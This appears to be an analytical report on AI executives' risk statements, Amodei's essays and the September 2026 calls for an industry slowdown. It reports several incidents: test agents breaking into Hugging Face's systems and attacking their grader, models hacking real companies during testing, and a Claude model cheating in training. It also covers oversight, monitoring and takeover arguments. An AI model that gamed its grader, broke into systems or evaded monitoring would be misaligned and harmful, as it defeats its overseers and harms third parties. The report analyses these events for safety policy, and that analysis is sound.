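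Huang also said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. In a CBS interview excerpted four days later, he put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0%, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). He said the industry should go "as fast as we can, irrespective of anybody else", though The Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown* reported his caveat that Nvidia would never ship anything unsafe. He also predicted that a slowdown would not happen.

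These remarks are less contradictory than they sound, since a company can pause when it has lost control and hurry the rest of the time. The 0% estimate also covers only about four years. Even so, a lack of good evidence for a probability justifies uncertainty rather than an estimate of zero. Controls on finished products also would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack. Google has since confirmed that Gemini got into three real companies' systems during a security test. Google said the model stopped each time it realised the systems were real, and the company did not consider this misalignment.

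Huang's financial incentives differ from the developers'. A leading developer might gain from a slowdown that held back its rivals, while for Nvidia any delay in training or building data centres mostly means fewer chips sold. When a model harms someone, the developer faces the lawsuits and public blame rather than Nvidia. Huang therefore has a strong commercial reason to play down the danger and none to exaggerate it. This doesn't make him wrong, but critics who discount Amodei's warnings because he sells AI should discount Huang's reassurance equally.

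Investors sold shares in response to the calls for a slowdown, according to Business Today (2026). The fall in prices is better evidence about expected revenue than about existential risk, because an investor who correctly predicted human extinction could not profit from it.

Microsoft supplies computing power, develops its own models and is OpenAI's largest corporate investor. On 13 September its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that if AI "is not helping humanity and under human control, it's not worth pursuing" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators. He also wanted companies to own the systems that learn from their data and not depend on a single AI provider. This position suits Microsoft's business, which sells access to many models.

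Nadella's condition sounds firmer than anything from Huang or Zuckerberg, because it implies that some AI should not be built. But he doesn't say in the post what evidence would persuade Microsoft that a system was no longer under human control, or how soon it would then stop. Any test would probably have to come from Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which includes a capability threshold for loss of control.

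### Chinese developers

Peng Zhang, chief executive of Zhipu, now also called Z.ai, signed the October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, a stricter limit than any of his American counterparts has endorsed. Zhipu also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say in them when a risk would be intolerable.

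METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an independent evaluator, listed twelve companies with frontier AI safety policies in late 2025. The list included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, but not Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot. Their absence doesn't show that these four lack internal safeguards, much less that their leaders think the danger is imaginary.

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that he was optimistic about AI but pessimistic about its effect on society. He was talking mainly about AI replacing people's work over the next two decades, so his remarks don't show what DeepSeek thinks about extinction.

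Zuckerberg and other opponents of a slowdown argue that it would let China pull ahead. Zhang's signature is modest evidence that some Chinese developers would accept a limit that applied to everyone, although he can't commit his competitors or his government. In 2023, China and the United States were among 28 countries that acknowledged the need to cooperate to prevent "catastrophic harm" from AI.

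## Dario Amodei's essays from October 2024 to June 2026

Amodei has published three long essays about AI on his personal website. The first, from October 2024, is mostly about its benefits. The second, from January 2026, is about its dangers and what to do about them. It is about 20,000 words long, while Zuckerberg set out his views on AI that August in about 6,500. The third, from June 2026, is about government policy. All three use the same image of the technology, but by the third Amodei wanted governments to be able to stop a company from releasing a model.

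### Why he wrote about benefits first

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei explained why he and Anthropic had said so little about AI's benefits. He thought market forces would deliver many of them anyway, whereas people could still change how likely the risks were. He also worried that an AI company praising AI sounds like a propagandist, disliked executives who talk like prophets, and thought that a science-fiction tone stops people from taking the subject seriously. He called the risks the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future, so his emphasis on them didn't mean he expected a bad outcome.

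Amodei avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought it could exist as early as 2026.

He guessed that such a country could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in five to ten. He estimated that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, and that many more brilliant researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He didn't expect a hundredfold increase, because cells grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for others. He wrote in a footnote that AI would probably help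 build better AI, but that for similar reasons the effect would be smaller than readers might imagine.

He was less hopeful about politics, since he saw no strong reason to think AI would favour democracy or peace. Even in this essay, his most optimistic, he proposed an "entente strategy" in which democracies would develop AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that joined them.

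### Five dangers from one country

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asked what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million geniuses appeared somewhere in about 2027, thinking ten times as fast as everyone else. He thought powerful AI might be one or two years away, and he now treated AI self-improvement as urgent. He said AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might build its successors without people within one or two years.

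He first discussed the danger that the country might have hostile aims of its own. He called this "autonomy risk", which covers misalignment and loss of control. He thought the geniuses would have a good chance of taking over the world if they chose to, so the risk depended on whether they would. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated anyway and then began to misbehave in other ways, apparently because it had come to treat itself as a bad character. The researchers solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help them understand the environments.

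Anthropic's main defence is Constitutional AI, which now uses written principles to give Claude a stable character. Amodei also wanted more interpretability research, and wanted companies to monitor models in use and publish the problems they found. Because some companies wouldn't do this voluntarily, he wanted laws too, starting with transparency requirements.

Amodei argued that AI could help a murderer even if it obeyed its users perfectly. He wrote that the people able to release a plague have mostly been highly trained, with careers to lose, while the people who want to kill at random have mostly lacked the skill. AI could change that by guiding an unskilled person through the work over weeks or months. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas.

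He thought the best objection was that few violent people would have the patience for such a project, but he considered this flimsy protection. Anthropic runs filters that block dangerous biological answers, and they account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He also wanted DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders for pathogens. He wanted better vaccines, air purification and early detection too, but expected less from them because a pathogen spreads by itself while a response takes organisation.

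He worried even more about governments and other large organisations using AI to seize power. Drone armies, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda could let a dictator rule without the cooperation of soldiers or officials. He feared the Chinese Communist Party most, followed by democratic governments, other undemocratic states with large data centres, and AI companies. He wanted democracies to deny China chips and use AI for defence, but never for mass surveillance or propaganda at home. He also proposed an international taboo on such uses and closer scrutiny of AI companies.

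Amodei warned that even a peaceful "country of geniuses", his term for powerful AI, could severely disrupt the labour market. He repeated his 2025 prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he feared that extreme wealth would give a few people control of politics. His remedies included better data on job losses, reassigning workers, philanthropy and progressive taxes.

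The last category, indirect effects, covers other problems that could arise when a century of change happens in a decade, such as reckless alterations to human biology, addiction to AI companions or a loss of purpose. He proposed little beyond making models act in their users' long-term interests, and hoped that trustworthy AI would help with the rest.

These dangers differ greatly in severity. A hostile AI could cause extinction, and so might "mirror life", synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules that nothing on Earth could digest. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived it, but mass unemployment by itself would not be.

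### Against "doomerism"

Amodei also told readers to avoid "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. It seemed to him that some of the least sensible people had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and he thought they had made a backlash inevitable by demanding extreme action without enough evidence. But he also wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than it had been in 2023.

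Those views are compatible, because the danger depends on what AI can do, while his complaint was about tone and certainty. But if the danger is closer now, the people who asked for precautions in 2023 look less foolish than he suggests, even if some of them were too certain.

Critics more worried about AI than Amodei blame the backlash mainly on companies and investors with money at stake. They also think "autonomy risk" is too mild a name for AI killing everyone. They have a point about the label, but Amodei wrote several times under that heading about AI exterminating humanity.

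### Single-minded goals

The most substantial dispute is over the pessimists' argument itself. In Amodei's summary, they argue that an AI trained on many different tasks learns to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal (an idea called instrumental convergence). Once the AI is capable enough, they argue, it seizes control of the world and disempowers or destroys humanity, probably as a side effect.

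He objected that this was a vague conceptual argument that people had mistaken for proof. He thought it rested on a hidden assumption that an AI must pursue "a single, coherent, narrow goal" and choose its actions purely for their results. Anthropic's research suggested instead that models pick up many humanlike characters, or "personas", from the text they learn from, and that later training seems to select among these more than it creates a new goal.

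Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has answered that the number of goals makes no difference. He and his colleagues described a superintelligence that wanted only paperclips because that case was easier to explain. One that wanted a hundred things would do much the same, because most of its wants would take fairly few resources to satisfy and it would put nearly everything into the hardest one.

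Suppose an AI divides its resources between two goals. Spending *a* on paperclips is worth ln(1 + *a*) to it, which grows ever more slowly but without limit. Spending *b* on staples is worth *b*/(1 + *b*), which never reaches 1. With 10 units to spend, the AI does best by putting 8 into paperclips and 2 into staples. With a million units, it does best by putting only about 1,000, or 0.1%, into staples, so it behaves almost as if paperclips were its only goal.

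So the critics are right that they have argued for single-mindedness as a conclusion. But in the same example, the amount spent on staples rises from 2 units to about 1,000. If the AI's lesser goal were human welfare, correctly understood, people might do very well on 0.1% of its resources. The argument therefore also depends on the premise that training will either fail to give an AI any such goal or give it a distorted one. Amodei's evidence about humanlike characters is relevant to that premise, although a humanlike character can also be cruel.

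His objection is stronger against the other half of the assumption, that an AI will consistently choose whatever action best serves its goals. Existing models don't reliably behave that way. The critics reply that power is also useful to an agent that follows rules or tries to be virtuous, and that a sufficiently advanced AI would lose its quirks. The second reply is a prediction about future systems, so evidence from weaker ones can't refute it. Amodei noted that models become more coherent over long tasks as they grow more capable, which gives the critics some support.

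Amodei showed that the pessimists' argument falls short of proof, though, as they showed, he had described it badly. He named LeCun as someone who held the opposite view but named no pessimists, so readers couldn't easily check his summary of their argument.

Amodei did accept a more modest case for existential danger, in which training produces many kinds of strange behaviour, some of it persistent and some of that destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that people deserve to die because they eat animals. He thought such a failure was a real risk but rejected the idea that theory alone made it probable. The difference matters for policy, because disclosure rules may be a sensible start while the danger is uncertain but would be far too weak if it were probable.

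### What his percentages cover

Amodei has given two well-known estimates, and journalists have described them in different ways.

| Date | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| By June 2025 | 10–25% | Destruction of humanity or a "catastrophic outcome", depending on the report |
| 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| January 2026 | None, but "our odds are good" | Overcoming the risks in his essay |
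| September 2026 | None, but "very low" on the right path | Something going wrong |

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) presented the 10–25% range as Amodei's p(doom), which it defined as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) used the same range for the chance of a catastrophic outcome, which is a broader category.

Amodei gave the 25% figure in an onstage interview in Washington. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the interviewer asked for his p(doom), and Amodei replied that he hated the term. He gave a 25% chance of things going really badly and a 75% chance of their going "really, really well". He was probably giving a rough impression, since the two add up to 100% and leave no chance of an outcome in between. He also didn't say which disasters he was counting, or over what period.

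A year later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) listed his 25% just after Hinton's 10–20% estimate for human extinction. The two figures may be estimates of different things, so they don't show that Amodei is more pessimistic than Hinton.

By September 2026, Amodei had stopped giving a number for the risk. That month, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him about Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but thought a single percentage made the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper*. He argued that the risk would be very low if the industry and governments chose well, and higher if they didn't. According to NDTV Profit's *Can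 AI Kill Humans?*, he said he "used to talk" in unconditional probabilities because they were an easy way to express some chance of failure that was "not all that high".

Many people would call 25% high. Amodei's newer answer can still be consistent with that figure. If the chance of disaster were 5% on a good path and 45% on a bad one, and the two paths were equally likely, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.45, or 25%. Amodei is right that people can influence which path they take. But someone deciding whether AI companies should continue also needs to know how likely he thinks the bad path is, and he no longer gives a figure for that.

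### From disclosure to blocking releases

Kahn (2026), Fortune's AI editor, thought the remedies in Amodei's January essay were more newsworthy than the warnings, most of which Amodei had given before. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* highlights the economic proposals, including taxes on AI profits and a pledge by Anthropic's founders to give away 80% of their wealth. Kahn also called the essay partly a marketing message, but he didn't accuse Amodei of insincerity.

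Kahn was right about what was new, but none of these proposals would stop a misaligned AI. In January, Amodei relied mainly on Anthropic's own research, export controls and disclosure laws such as SB 53 to address the existential dangers. He called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology almost as fast, and that if every democracy held back, autocracies would continue. The most he thought possible was "a slight moderation", in which export controls would give democracies a lead of a few years and they would use some of it to be careful. He said he would support much stronger measures only with stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

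Five months later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei said the evidence now existed. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had shown that frontier AI could threaten banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious autonomy risks perhaps not long after.

He based the new rules on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look at four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, subject to protections against political favouritism. Developers would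 also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

Amodei said in January what would change his mind and then changed it, which counts in his favour. The evidence from Mythos was about hacking, though, and he applied it to three other dangers as well. That was sensible, since nobody should wait for a successful biological attack before testing whether models can help with one, but he could have reasoned the same way in January. He had already asked the Senate for testing and auditing of powerful models in July 2023. In June he defended the years spent on transparency by arguing that earlier rules would probably have missed the most important risks.

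Much of the June essay develops ideas from the other two. The entente became a coalition whose members would have to reject AI-powered repression. His hopes for medicine led him to ask for faster drug approval, because regulators who now take seven or eight years to approve a drug could not keep up with many more good ones. He wanted strict rules for AI models but worried more about excessive regulation of the discoveries they would make possible.

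The power to block applies to deployment, and Amodei doesn't say whether that includes a company's internal use of a model. Tyre found the same gap in Hassabis's plan. Amodei also wrote that AI might soon look less like an aircraft and more like nuclear material, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures, but he didn't say how anyone would recognise when that had happened. In September, three months after the essay, he called on the whole industry to slow down.

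## The calls to slow down in September 2026

In January 2026 Amodei called a substantial slowdown "fundamentally untenable". In June he asked for a government power to block dangerous releases, but he did not ask anyone to build AI more slowly. By mid-September he wanted the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI's chief scientist had said much the same six days earlier, and between the two statements, two Anthropic researchers said publicly that AI could kill everyone.

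People were still thinking about the Hugging Face attack because METR, the independent evaluator, had published its investigation on 26 August. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to. They had also tried to break into the program grading them, and sacrificed copies of themselves so that the group could succeed.

### "An Alien Mind"

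Jakub Pachocki published "An Alien Mind" on OpenAI's website on 6 September. He recalled a night in mid-2023 when early results from a new way of training models to reason convinced him that he would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *An Alien Mind*). Three years later, OpenAI's internal results led him to strongly expect that progress could continue at the same speed into recursive self-improvement.

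OpenAI's chief scientist mainly argued that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until developers agreed on safety standards, and he wanted governments to prioritize international coordination. His claim was compatible with OpenAI continuing at maximum speed for a while. The company had released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, three days earlier.

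Pachocki had technical reasons for worrying. He distinguished goal alignment (whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it has been given) from value alignment (whether it also tries to do the right thing by human standards). The Hugging Face agents show the difference, since they determinedly pursued a good score and ignored whose computers they were breaking into. He thought the fundamental difficulty was getting good values to carry over into situations that training had not covered. OpenAI had also invested heavily in reading its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act, but this was becoming less effective at catching bad behaviour.

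He thought the main remaining argument for building stronger models was that they could defend computer systems against other strong models. That argument would be much weaker if all the leading developers slowed down together, because it depends on somebody else continuing to build them.

Pachocki also acknowledged that OpenAI chooses which abilities to improve. He wrote that it could have made its models better at mathematics but gave this lower priority because recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research seemed more urgent. Mowshowitz would have preferred the opposite choice. If a company can steer its research this way, competition doesn't fully explain why its models are getting better at building their successors. Pachocki argued that the same skills may be needed to solve alignment, and he was ultimately counting on AI researchers to help solve it.

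He promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". This goes further than Altman's 2023 promise to reconsider how OpenAI released its models, because it covers making them. But outsiders could not tell when the "as needed" condition had been met. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI also reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*).

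### Coxon resigns and Hubinger gives a number

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that "neither company is acting responsibly". About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but they believed nobody else would act responsibly and so felt they had to get to superintelligence first. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quoted him calling this a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch "from a private company's Slack". Anthropic had argued in 2023 that safety research needed a company near the frontier. Coxon objected that the same reasoning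 can justify any speed, as long as somebody less careful is close behind.

Coxon also wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private. This is the opposite of the charge that companies exaggerate the danger to advertise their products. Coxon's account is the only evidence readers have of the private conversations, but he had worked at both companies, and a colleague soon supported part of what he said in public.

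That colleague, Evan Hubinger, leads alignment science at Anthropic. On 9 September he wrote that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next decade above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but was "not clearly on track" to align superintelligence.

Hubinger's estimate is easier to interpret than most because he named both an outcome and a period. Amodei's 25% estimate from a year earlier was the chance of things going "really, really badly", and he gave no date. Hubinger wrote that the risk from existing models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which was "happening faster than we thought" (Hindustan Times' *'We really believe AI could kill all humans'*). So his estimate doesn't contradict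 Anthropic's statement, a month before, that its current models were very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment.

Coxon gave no probability, but he thought "things could be out of control already" by the end of 2027 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board that month, was almost as alarmed. He saw a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

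People inside the companies had said such things before, but to a smaller audience. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun suggested that many Americans were already angry about data centres and distrusted AI companies, and that the Hugging Face attack persuaded some of them that safety researchers were describing something real. They had previously seen those researchers as part of the same Silicon Valley crowd.

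### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He asked companies to pace their work rather than stop training models, and he expected progress to "still seem fast".

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. In October 2024 he had expected this effect to be smaller than his readers might imagine. In September 2026 he wrote that recursive self-improvement had begun across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

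OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays fits this account but is weak evidence for it. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI would be getting about four times the work its staff could do alone. But the ratio measures how much the agents work, not how useful the work is, and much of it may be experiments that a good researcher would have skipped.

Amodei's second reason was the Hugging Face attack. He granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but argued that this was because the agents had limited ability, not because they behaved well. He said a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have done catastrophic damage. He also said the attack was not just one company's failure, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere. Three of Anthropic's own models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according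 to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026).

### What could happen in 6 to 12 months

Amodei then said he worried that in 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), agents like these might be able to seize control of the whole internet by building a hard-to-remove botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. His forecast dominated the headlines.

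This is a forecast about what AI will be able to do. Amodei did not say that a swarm would attack or give a probability that one would. He also assumed that the agents would be about as misaligned as those in July, though better training might prevent that. The harm he described is catastrophic in this report's sense but not existential, although he thought the possible damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without adequate safeguards.

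A model can have an ability without using it, so he won't be proven wrong if September 2027 passes without a giant botnet. Evaluators could check his forecast more directly by testing whether the strongest models can take over many computers on an isolated network. He was extrapolating from one incident and a few months of unusually fast progress, so the dates are less reliable than the general point that a more capable swarm would do more damage.

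### Why now and not in 2023

Amodei thought a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways worth studying. He believed that if developers had an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

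This resembles the race argument that Scott Alexander reconstructed from OpenAI's position in 2023, in which careful developers wait to slow down until systems are nearly dangerous. Alexander doubted that anyone would slow down when that time came. To his credit, Amodei was saying that it had come.

But Amodei was too quick to dismiss the March 2023 letter's proposal. The shared safety protocols and outside audits it asked for did not require a model capable of deception. In 2026 he was asking for outside evaluators, common standards, and more time for the public to deliberate. Starting on those institutions earlier would have left less to improvise. He could reply, as he did about regulation in June, that rules written in 2023 would probably have missed the most important risks.

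Gaining the time Amodei wanted would also require a larger slowdown than the word "pacing" suggests. If models would reach a critical level in *T* months at the present pace, and developers want *E* extra months, development must proceed at *T*/(*T* + *E*) of the present pace. If the critical level is 12 months away, gaining a year means going half as fast. If it is six months away, gaining two years means going a fifth as fast. Amodei may have meant a more distant level than the one at which a botnet becomes possible. If that level were three years away, gaining a year would require only a 25% reduction in pace.

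### The three steps

The first step was for every frontier developer to host embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei gave a good reason for it. Anthropic's reports on its models already ran to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator who can read internal messages and watch a training run might notice what a report leaves out.

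Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, but his plan would give evaluators less independence than bank examiners have. Examiners work for the supervisor, whereas the AI company would invite and contract its evaluators and keep a "narrow" power to redact what they publish, as The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* pointed out. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, noted that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. The evaluators' duties, as Amodei described them, also don't include stopping anything, so if they reported publicly that a company was breaking its promises, somebody else would have to act.

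Companies also choose which outside evaluators get access. A week before Coxon resigned, Anthropic disclosed that it had not shared its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with security bodies outside the United States. These include Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to CBS News.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law, so Amodei wanted a waiver. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought legislation might take too long and that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime. He first proposed principles for that legislation in November, in a sequel to the essay.

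The third step was to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China's. Amodei described four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level was a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, modelled on SALT, the talks that capped American and Soviet missiles in the 1970s.

Satellites could be used to count missiles, but not to measure how fast AI is improving itself. From outside, a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. The New Indian Express gave a better precedent, the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Evaluators inside American laboratories could provide some of the missing measurements for the second step, but they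 would not have access to Chinese laboratories. Even with access, they would have to agree on what to measure. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open AI models, argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause".

Amodei wrote that the steps need not happen in order. The order still matters for judging the plan, because Anthropic could take only the first step on its own, and that step alone does not slow AI development.

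### What the other executives accepted

Altman replied within hours, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier". He said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks and promised to adopt independent evaluators too (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* correctly noted that neither Altman nor Musk had accepted the full plan, though many reports treated the three responses as one endorsement.

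| Executive | The need for a slower pace | Embedded evaluators | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Agreed | Promised them at OpenAI | Not in his reply, though he had called for an international body in June |
| Musk | Agreed, then qualified it | No commitment | No specific policy |
| Hassabis | Expressed support | No reported commitment | Had proposed his own standards body in July |

Musk qualified his endorsement by adding that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could choose not to release new capabilities, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This took back much of what he had endorsed, because Amodei was asking for slower improvement, including inside laboratories. Withholding models from the public would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

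None of the three said how much the industry should slow down. Altman's promise about evaluators was the only new commitment and the only one outsiders could later verify.

### Are the companies still racing?

Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's accusation and addressed only part of it. Amodei accepted that competition made the risks worse and that developers should slow down. But he made the slowdown depend on coordination, which leaves a company free to continue at full speed while it waits for the others. Coxon was optimistic that American laboratories could reach pacing agreements after the Hugging Face attack, but thought preventing a global race might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

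The companies' finances were another reason for doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom and was willing to accept that his concern was genuine. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares, and boasting of a market worth $30 trillion, and he didn't think an industry in that position should police itself. Karpf's objection is about who would be in charge, so it applies even if Amodei is sincere. A better reply to it is that Amodei also asked for government involvement, although the first step and the voluntary standards would start without it.

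### A safety agreement or a cartel

An agreement among the leading companies to limit progress could also protect them from competition, so critics revived the charge of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued half a century ago that such capture is the norm. Rules that require a certificate for every model with a certain ability may preserve whatever ranking of companies exists when the rules take effect.

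Some of Amodei's competitors had already acted on this suspicion. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company SpaceXAI called the president in August to object that a proposed industry self-regulator would entrench the top three laboratories, and the proposal failed. Musk endorsed Amodei a few weeks later.

One reply, from the same article, is that the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. That is a weak defence, because the Pentagon would not be the regulator. A stronger one is that Amodei put outside evaluators first. Cartels work best in private, and it would be harder to disguise a commercial deal as a safety measure if evaluators were free to report what they found. This defence depends on the evaluators being independent, so it matters a great deal who pays them.

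Sacks objected that the two leading companies need nobody's permission to slow down. That is partly true, because a company with a lead can give up some of that lead to be more careful without an agreement, as Anthropic did when it delayed its Mythos models. Once the lead is gone, slowing down alone mostly changes which company develops more advanced AI first. Sacks also argued, as Zuckerberg did, that legal liability already gives companies a reason to avoid misalignment, but liability is a weak deterrent to a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

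Hugging Face, the victim, argued that safety needs openness. There is a good case for sharing more information about incidents, since the companies that agents attack need to know what to defend against. Releasing the models' weights, a different kind of openness, would give attackers the same tools. Embedded evaluators are a limited compromise because only a few outsiders see a great deal, and everyone else depends on what those outsiders choose and are allowed to publish.

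### Trump's objection and China

President Trump rejected calls to slow down AI twice within days. While visiting Ireland, he said that slowing down would give China an advantage and that "whoever wins AI, wins". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

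Calling the danger a conspiracy doesn't address the evidence, but the point about China is serious. Amodei agreed that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. He wanted tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on answers from another developer's model. These measures would make a slowdown safer for the United States, but would also make China less likely to join one. Alberto reported that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

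A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, treats the problem as a game between a leader and a laggard. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control, and how sure they are that there is a prize. In one outcome both pause, and in another both race. In a third, each would rather pause but fears that the other will cheat. In the fourth, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The New Indian Express matched Amodei's essay to this fourth outcome and reported the preprint's finding that the laggard stops racing if it fears catastrophe more, but not if it has fewer chips. Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing.

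A simple calculation suggests that chip controls and beliefs about the danger could both affect whether a laggard races. Suppose racing gives it a 20% chance of a prize worth 100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe that it counts as a loss of 120. Racing is then worth 0.2 × 100 − 0.15 × 120 = 2, so it races. If it comes to count the catastrophe as a loss of 140, racing is worth −1. If it still counts the loss as 120 but chip controls cut its chance of winning to 15%, racing is worth −3. The preprint's finding therefore depends on the details of its model. But the finding does point to an easier measure that Amodei neglected, which is sharing evidence about dangerous incidents. That evidence might change how the Chinese government sees its own interests, and sharing some of it would not require China to trust American intentions.

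How much this matters depends on how long a slowdown has to last. The one or two years of slowdown that Amodei wanted might fit within an American lead over China, especially if export controls had lengthened it. Lifland (2026) later argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require a deal with China. Altman and Amodei both went on to address the United Nations, but the American and Chinese governments can each veto any binding measure in its Security Council.

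### Loss of control or careless testing

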